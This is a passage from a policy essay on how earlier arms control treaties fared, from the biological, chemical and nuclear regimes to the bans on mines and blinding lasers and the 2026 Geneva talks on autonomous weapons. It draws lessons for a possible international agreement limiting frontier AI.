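From 1995 to 2001, diplomats tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft would have required members to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept some randomly chosen visits and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

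Both complaints could be true, though they sound contradictory. The tanks in which a company grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a cheat might clean them before inspectors arrived. An honest company would still have to show outsiders how it worked. Several other governments had also objected to important parts of the text, but because the United States refused it, they never had to say whether they would have accepted it.

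Iraq is the best evidence on whether inspectors can find a germ programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They noticed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but admitted filling weapons with them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. So inspection worked, but it took four years in a defeated country under sanctions. The 2001 text offered inspectors much less access.

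The difficulty with AI, as in biology, is that a forbidden project and a lawful one can use identical equipment. At least for now, though, training a frontier system takes far more equipment than growing anthrax does.

### Destroying 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched. The OPCW also routinely inspects civilian chemical plants. It confirmed that the United States destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky (OPCW, 2023). Its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of more than 72,304 tonnes, according to a separate statement (OPCW, 2023).

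Nearly all of this belonged to two countries. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The convention allowed ten years from 1997, or up to fifteen with an extension, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. Other members complained but did not leave over either delay, probably because inspectors could confirm that the stocks were shrinking. Without verification, missing the deadline by eleven years would have looked very much like cheating.

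India's case shows that compulsory declarations can reveal hidden weapons. In 1992 India and Pakistan jointly stated that they had no chemical weapons. After joining the convention, India declared about 1,000 tonnes, and it had destroyed them all by 2009. The government had been willing to mislead Pakistan, but it disclosed the weapons when it faced inspectors. It could instead have tried to hide them or stayed out of the treaty.

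Inspectors can only certify the destruction of weapons they know about. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention, and the Arms Control Association notes that many countries accuse Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks. Members can demand challenge inspections of one another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. One reason may be that a government whose demand turns up nothing looks foolish and can expect a similar demand in return.

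### Syria after it joined

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) puts the dead at more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then helped arrange a deal under which Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried the chemicals away during the civil war. This is one of the better examples of a threat of force producing disarmament, though Russia's support for the deal also helped.

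Assad had not given up all his chemical weapons. In 2014 his forces began dropping chlorine, a common industrial chemical that he could lawfully possess for other purposes. In April 2017 they used sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing around 90 people. OPCW inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start and kept returning with questions, but they could not force their way into a site.

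The Security Council promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke the agreement. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. Later that year, Russian vetoes ended the joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW that had blamed Assad's government for Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017 and joined Britain and France in further strikes after a chlorine attack on Douma in 2018. Chemical attacks became rare after that, but by then Assad was winning the war and had less need of them.

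OPCW members found a partial way around the UN Security Council veto, because no single country can block a vote in the organisation. In 2018 a majority gave it the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2021 members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office there. Assad stayed in power despite both measures, until rebels overthrew his government in December 2024.

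Inspectors were right to be suspicious of Syria for more than a decade, but they could prove it only after the government changed. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that they found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May 2026, and that the new government has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and opened sites that inspectors could not enter before. In August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). It was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. Members have restored Syria's rights, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports that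 Syria now wants a timetable for ending the remaining special measures.

### Nerve agents and tear gas

Russia is a harder case than Syria because it has its own veto. In March 2018 someone put Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who had no connection with him, died that July after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Novichok also nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Britain blames Russia for both attacks. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, adds that Navalny was "highly likely" killed with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies responsibility.

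The OPCW's laboratories confirmed which poison was used in Salisbury. Britain and more than twenty allies expelled some 150 Russian diplomats, and several governments imposed sanctions. In 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win enough votes to keep its seat on the OPCW's executive council. These measures didn't need the Security Council's approval, and they were mild compared with the economic sanctions Russia already faced for invading Ukraine.

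The main chemical used in Ukraine is tear gas. The convention lets police use it but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare, which closed the gap that the United States had relied on in Vietnam. OPCW experts found tear gas in samples from the front line in 2024 and 2025 but did not say who had used it. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, blaming Russia. According to the British statement, the OPCW's staff have confirmed that the investigation's methods meet their standards. Britain wants the OPCW itself to name those responsible, as it did in Syria. Britain also raised reports of chemical attacks in Sudan, and said the norm against chemical weapons was under greater pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention.

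Soldiers are using tear gas in Ukraine largely to drive enemies out of trenches and into the open, where shells and drones can kill them. This is a breach of the ban, but it falls far short of the chlorine and mustard gas attacks of the First World War. The destruction of the big stockpiles may be part of the reason armies have not returned to gas warfare on that scale. An army that wanted to do so would first have to rebuild a chemical weapons industry, and other countries would have a fair chance of noticing.

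### The bargain over nuclear weapons

President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There were four then, and there are nine today: Russia, the United States, France, Britain, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate that together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty and had reason to make the future sound frightening, so the gap between his numbers and today's does not measure what later treaties achieved. But informed people in the 1960s expected the bomb to spread much further than it has.

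The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, those members get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will pursue disarmament. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so they did not violate the treaty by building nuclear weapons.

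An earlier and more ambitious American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activity, but it failed. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. They doubt that the United States and China will agree on limits for AI before the two countries reach a similar understanding.

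Lennart Finke argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that many governments accepted nuclear inspectors, an unprecedented degree of outside control, because they believed a nuclear war would be unbearable. Finke expects that governments would also care less about sovereignty in an AI treaty if they were frightened enough. This seems partly right, but many of the countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 had no prospect of building a bomb and no nuclear industry to inspect, so they gave up nothing by accepting inspections.

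### North Korea's way out

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors found from samples that it had done so several times. When they asked to see two sites where they suspected North Korea was hiding the waste from this work, it refused and, in March 1993, announced it was leaving the treaty.

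The inspectors had done their job within a year, and governments then had to decide how to respond. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon but feared this would start another Korean war. In 1994 it agreed instead to supply fuel oil and help build two civilian reactors if North Korea froze its plutonium programme and stayed in the treaty. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. It broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, declared in January 2003 that it had left the treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

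The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it says that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest in 1993. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. This lack of recognition has made little practical difference. The IAEA's board still discusses safeguards in North Korea, and the European Union contributed its *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) to one such discussion, but the agency has had no inspectors there since 2009.

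The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test and tightened them repeatedly, with Russian and Chinese support, until 2017. North Korea kept building nuclear weapons. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts that monitored existing sanctions. By then North Korea was supplying Russia with shells for the war in Ukraine.

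Drafters of AI treaties disagree about how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. Scher and colleagues would require a year. Finke recommends four months, because developers have built a frontier data centre in about that time and members would want to be free to respond if an outsider caught up. A short notice period makes governments more willing to join, but a country could then prepare while still a member and leave when it was ready, much as North Korea did.

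Inspection worked better in South Africa. It built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The IAEA then went through the country's factory records and accounted for the uranium, which gave other countries good reason to believe that the bombs were gone. A similar inspection in the 1970s could have helped convince the Soviet Union that the United States had stopped making germ weapons.

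### Bombing nuclear sites

Some governments have enforced the ban on nuclear weapons themselves. In 1981 Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq, which was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to argue that the bombing pushed Saddam Hussein from a hesitant interest in nuclear weapons into a large secret programme. That programme ended only after the Gulf War of 1991. But Syria doesn't seem to have tried again after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007.

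Inspections have also failed to prevent a war even when they found no evidence of a weapons programme. In March 2003 the IAEA reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded that month anyway, and American investigators later reached the same conclusion as the agency.

Iran, the largest recent case, limited its uranium enrichment and accepted unusually thorough inspections under a 2015 deal with six powers. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. In 2018 Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal, and the following year Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, close to weapons grade and enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

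On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined in soon afterwards. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three of Iran's enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran responded by suspending cooperation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports Iran's complaint that the agency had not condemned the attacks. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites that autumn, but a second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes. Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* notes that this war also started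 a day after an IAEA report, which described renewed activity near the bombed sites.

The attacks seem to have set Iran's programme back. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has seen no sign of Iran trying to repair the damaged sites. But nobody outside Iran knows what has happened to the uranium. The agency thinks more than 200 kilograms of it is still at one site. The agency visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that it has had no access to Iran's other facilities and cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some material. Iran says inspectors may return to the damaged sites once the war has ended for good and its other conditions are met. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections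 resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

Bombs fell on Iran the day after an inspectors' report came out, and a country that has experienced this will probably be reluctant to invite inspectors back. The inspectors did not order the strikes, and Iran had obstructed them for years beforehand. Still, force and inspection worked against each other, and the same problem would probably arise if inspectors monitored data centres while rivals threatened to bomb them.

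In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, its first referral of Iran in twenty years. Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto new sanctions. Ali Vaez, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

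The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September. Russia and China called the step invalid and said they would not apply the sanctions. An AI treaty could copy the rule to make it harder for the great powers to protect a friend, but it could not make them carry out a penalty they opposed.

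### The 2026 review conference

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as the two before it had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, went through four drafts but didn't put the last one forward for adoption because he could see it would fail.

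The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 NPT Review Conference was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames mainly the Iran conflict. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its troops occupied, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on weapons in the Middle East. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes that these meetings should not focus on regional disputes.

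Viet had already cut a great deal from the draft to reach agreement. According to the United Nations record, the last version no longer mentioned North Korea's weapons, a successor to the expired New START treaty on American and Russian arsenals, or keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Still, not everyone would accept it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, pointed out that the treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document, and no member left the treaty over the failure. Viet nevertheless called a third failure "disastrous", and Nakamitsu warned the nuclear powers not to assume that other countries would keep their commitments if the powers neglected their own. The next conference is due in 2031.

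### How much of the restraint was self-interest

Factors other than treaties could explain much of this history. Nixon gave up biological weapons because he thought the United States didn't need them. By 1990 the American and Soviet stocks of chemical weapons were ageing, expensive to guard and of doubtful use between nuclear powers. Most of the countries that never built nuclear weapons either had no enemy that made them necessary or had an ally with a large nuclear arsenal.

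National interest is a weaker explanation for why some countries that wanted the bomb stopped pursuing it. South Korea was working towards one in the early 1970s because it had a hostile neighbour and its ally, the United States, had begun to withdraw troops. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 after the United States threatened the alliance and South Korea's supply of reactors. Giving up the bomb was in South Korea's interest by then only because of this American pressure.

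The selection problem that von Stein raised applies here too. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu adjusted for how likely each country was to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But their adjustment covers only differences that researchers can measure, and a government's private wish for a bomb is hard to measure.

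Sanctions against countries that have already started a nuclear weapons programme usually fail, as they did with North Korea. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that this record is misleading because the threat of sanctions deters the most vulnerable countries from ever starting. American law made such sanctions close to automatic in the late 1970s. Miller found that the countries that began new programmes after that depended little on the United States and had less to lose.

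Miller's finding gives reason to hope that a ban on superintelligence would hold in most countries, since they depend on a few suppliers for advanced chips and would have a lot to lose by starting to build it. It gives much less reason for hope about the suppliers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on the United States or the Soviet Union giving up the bomb, and the Soviet Union went on making germ weapons for nearly two decades after promising to stop.

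## Whether campaigns can ban weapons without the great powers: mines, lasers and autonomous weapons

On 13 October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Two years later, more than 120 countries signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines, without the United States, Russia or China. Campaigners did much to bring about both bans, and neither relies on an inspection agency. People who want to forbid autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, often cite these bans as models.

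### Blinding lasers

The laser ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members can add rules on particular weapons. Members may not use lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transfer them to anyone. Members may still develop and own these lasers, so the protocol mainly bans their use.

Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had argued for a ban on blinding lasers since the 1980s, and the United States had resisted. In 1995 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers that September and soon cancelled a rifle-mounted model. A Chinese company had been offering a portable laser for sale at arms fairs, but seems to have stopped making it within a few years.

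The usual explanation for the ban starts with horror at the injury, which eye doctors and psychologists brought together by the ICRC described as beyond medical repair. Some people replied that blinding a soldier is kinder than killing him, much as Senator Reed had argued in defence of gas, but this time the argument failed. Blinding lasers also had little military value, since a soldier close enough to blind an enemy can usually shoot him. Finally, the ban was defined narrowly enough that armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident.

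These reasons make the ban look easy to keep. In Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms, it was a shallow treaty, because it asked governments to give up something few of them badly wanted. No army is known for blinding its enemies with lasers, but perhaps few would have done so without the ban.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless proposed the protocol as a model for autonomous weapons in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). It argued that governments had overcome their early doubts about a laser ban, and that a ban on autonomous weapons could still allow useful robots, just as the protocol had allowed useful lasers. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers Is Poor Precedent for a Ban on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015). Autonomous weapons can do things other weapons can't, such as reacting to incoming missiles faster than a person could, and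 armies already had some. They also need not cause unusual injuries, since a bullet does the same damage whether a person or a machine aims it.

Events since 2015 have strengthened Crootof's case. In Ukraine both armies jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish its attack alone is much harder to stop. Campaigners have responded partly by seeking a narrower ban. The ICRC wants to ban only autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people, and to regulate the rest, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Navies could then keep guns that automatically shoot down missiles, but militaries would still give up far more than they did under the laser protocol.

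### How campaigners left the room over mines

Unlike blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines were cheap, familiar and used worldwide when the campaign against them began. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They first pursued a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which decides by consensus. In May 1996 its members agreed only on tighter restrictions. Armies could still lay anti-personnel mines if, for example, they fenced and marked the minefield or used mines that switched themselves off.

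In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, offered another route by inviting governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, although nobody had negotiated one. Austria wrote a draft, and countries such as Norway, Belgium, Mexico and South Africa helped organise the talks. Governments that did not want a ban could watch but had no veto. At the final negotiations in Oslo, delegates could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a delay of nine years, got neither, and stayed out.

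Leaving the consensus forum let the majority write a stricter rule. Members of the resulting Mine Ban Treaty may not use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, though many have needed extensions. But governments with some of the largest stocks, including Russia, China, India and Pakistan, never joined.

### What the mine ban changed

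According to the *Landmine Monitor*, an annual survey linked to the campaign, mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured about 9,000 people in 1999, roughly 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Researchers probably missed more casualties in the early years, so the fall up to 2013 may have been larger than it looks. The treaty can explain only part of that fall, because several wars had also ended and donors were paying for mine clearance. Much of the later rise came from wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine, and from home-made mines laid by armed groups outside government control.

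The effect on supply is clearer. Treaty members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. More than fifty countries once made them, and about forty have stopped, including Egypt and Israel, which never joined. Legal trade between countries has almost disappeared.

The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the mine ban treaty created a standard by which people judge even governments that reject it. The United States partly fits this argument. It has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and President Biden promised in 2022 not to use them outside Korea. But it had stopped exporting them in 1992, before there was a treaty, and in November 2024 Biden agreed to send some to Ukraine, which has joined the treaty. Russia has shown little restraint, and its army has laid enormous minefields in Ukraine since 2022.

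The mine ban therefore seems to have worked best on governments that did not expect to fight a major war on their own land. For those governments, mines were a minor weapon with a bad reputation, and the treaty was a good reason to get rid of them.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Several members changed their minds when they began to expect such a war. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland announced the same intention two weeks later. All five had given formal notice by August, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

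The ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their armies needed to be free to use any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern flank. They also wanted to show Russia that their countries would use every measure necessary, but promised to keep following the laws of war and to protect civilians. Russia was not bound by the treaty and was using mines heavily in Ukraine. Finland has to defend a border with Russia of about 1,340 kilometres with a small standing army and a large reserve.

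Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that if countries weakened their commitment, fighters elsewhere would find it easier to use mines again. Norway's border is much shorter than Finland's, and the two governments may have judged the military value of mines differently.

Ukraine could not leave the mine ban treaty, because a country that is at war when its six months' notice of withdrawal runs out remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty instead. The treaty does not mention suspension, and several members objected.

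None of the five countries that left had broken the treaty. They followed its rules for leaving and explained their decisions publicly, unlike the Soviet Union, which cheated on the ban on germ weapons. But they weighed the advantages and disadvantages of mines, which people who hold a taboo do not do. Finland and Poland had completed their entry only in 2012. A government may abandon a norm it has held for little more than a decade when it fears a neighbour, especially one that never accepted the norm. A government that gave up some kind of AI while its rival kept building it would be in a similar position.

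Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, have had a similar history. The CCW was the natural place to restrict them, but its members were making little progress. At their 2006 review conference, Austria's delegate complained that five years of work on anti-vehicle and similar mines had ended without an agreement, according to United Nations records. Norway started separate talks on cluster munitions within months, and governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China did not join. Textron, the last American manufacturer, nevertheless stopped making them in 2016, citing weak orders and the political climate. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the ban.

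### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons reached the UN through human rights rather than arms control. In an interview on *Global Dispatches*, Renata Dwan traced the discussion to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, who advised the Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. Heyns asked governments to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on rules. The CCW took up the subject in 2014.

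Once somebody switches on an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever its sensors match to a description. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the people who operate it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The weapon need not contain AI. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from a group of government experts, provisionally defines it as any combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. This definition includes naval guns that have defended ships against missiles for decades, so most of the argument has been about what people must still control.

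Australia, Brazil, Germany, Britain and others wanted to require "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Russia called it subjective and open to different interpretations, and the United States said it was a new term that the laws of war did not require. They had a point, since the phrase is about as vague as the "meaningful human control" in Markey and Lieu's bill on nuclear weapons. But such objections also suit a government that wants no new rule, and Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough.

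Support for a treaty grew anyway. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that had called for new law. By August 2026 the number was 130, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. That is two-thirds of the UN's members, twice the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm usually starts to spread by itself.

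In 2023 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 5 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States voted for it and China abstained. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a stronger text that called for negotiations. China abstained again, but this time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The majority had agreed to ask for more, but had lost the support of the country with the most advanced armed forces.

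The experts finished their work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that their text said human judgement and control were needed to comply with the law, and that it restricted systems that could not comply. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts, and the final version no longer mentioned ethics or whether a weapon's behaviour was predictable and could be explained. It also dropped all references to design and development, so any treaty based on it would start by banning only use.

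### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control. Campaigners wanted a binding treaty within a year. The Straits Times reports that the United States had offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding document.

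Russia stopped the conference on its first morning by objecting to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups. Without an agreed agenda, delegates did most of their work behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority still supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a Geneva group that wants a treaty, but his is the most detailed account of how the wording changed.

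| Stage of the conference | What delegates were considering |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mostly set out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiating an instrument, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
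| 3.30 a.m. | A mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By the last night, technicians needed the main hall for the opening of the world chess championship, so delegates moved to a smaller room upstairs. The talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

The majority kept giving way largely because of the consensus rule. Its members could not win by calling a vote, and Russia had little to lose if the conference collapsed, so each concession became the starting point for the next demand. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists that the delegates could not leave empty-handed, an admission that cannot have strengthened his position.

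The rule also makes it hard to know who really opposed a treaty, because governments don't have to reveal their positions in a vote. A diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively resisting negotiations, but Meyer thought other countries were hiding behind Russia. "Nobody's innocent," he said, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, gives his view some support. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also cites diplomats who thought the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a compromise in good faith. The United States still opposed binding rules, as did Israel.

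### What "elaborate" commits anyone to

Members have agreed that government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. They have not agreed that the instrument will be binding or that it will prohibit any weapon. Any member can still block the text or, at a later meeting, its adoption as a protocol.

This is a small advance on the previous mandate, under which the experts had to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). They now have to produce the instrument itself. But the word "elaborate" is discouraging, because members also agreed to "elaborate" possible measures after an equally disappointing conference in 2021, and in practice that meant ten days of meetings the following year.

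Elsewhere, a mandate to "elaborate" has led to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. The cybercrime committee knew it was writing a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate doesn't mention one, and that omission matters more than the absence of the word "negotiate".

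António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), she says the way to a binding instrument "is still open" and urges governments to make it as strong as possible. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result "could have been much worse", according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

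Campaigners were angrier. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said governments had decided it was enough to talk about the weapons for a fourteenth year. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Nakamitsu is right that nobody has ruled out a treaty, though a UN official who hopes to keep Russia and the United States in the talks would have to say at least that. The campaigners' forecast is probably better, because the governments that removed "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in November will have the same veto in 2028, and by then their armies will depend more on these weapons.

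### A treaty outside the forum

Governments that want binding rules do not have to wait for 2028. Stop Killer Robots points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can call a negotiating conference open to every country. That takes 65 of the 128 members, and in September Human Rights Watch counted 70 in favour of negotiations. This route might not avoid the veto entirely, because Article 8 requires countries to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus.

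The General Assembly is a safer choice. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. A group of willing countries could also meet on its own, as some did for mines and cluster munitions. The mine treaty was ready for signature fourteen months after Axworthy proposed it.

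Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined. It could still shrink the market, as the bans on mines and cluster munitions did, and give banks and engineers a reason to stay out of the business. It might also make it harder for armed groups and criminals to get the weapons, a risk that worries the UN human rights office. A small country with no plans to build autonomous weapons would gain these benefits and give up almost nothing.

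The main producers would lose less from a ban on autonomous weapons than they did from the mine ban. A company can sell a remotely piloted drone and add autonomy later through a software update, so a member state might not know, or might not admit, what it had bought. Breaches would also be hard to prove. A mine stays in the ground for years and deminers can identify it, but the wreckage of a drone seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target.

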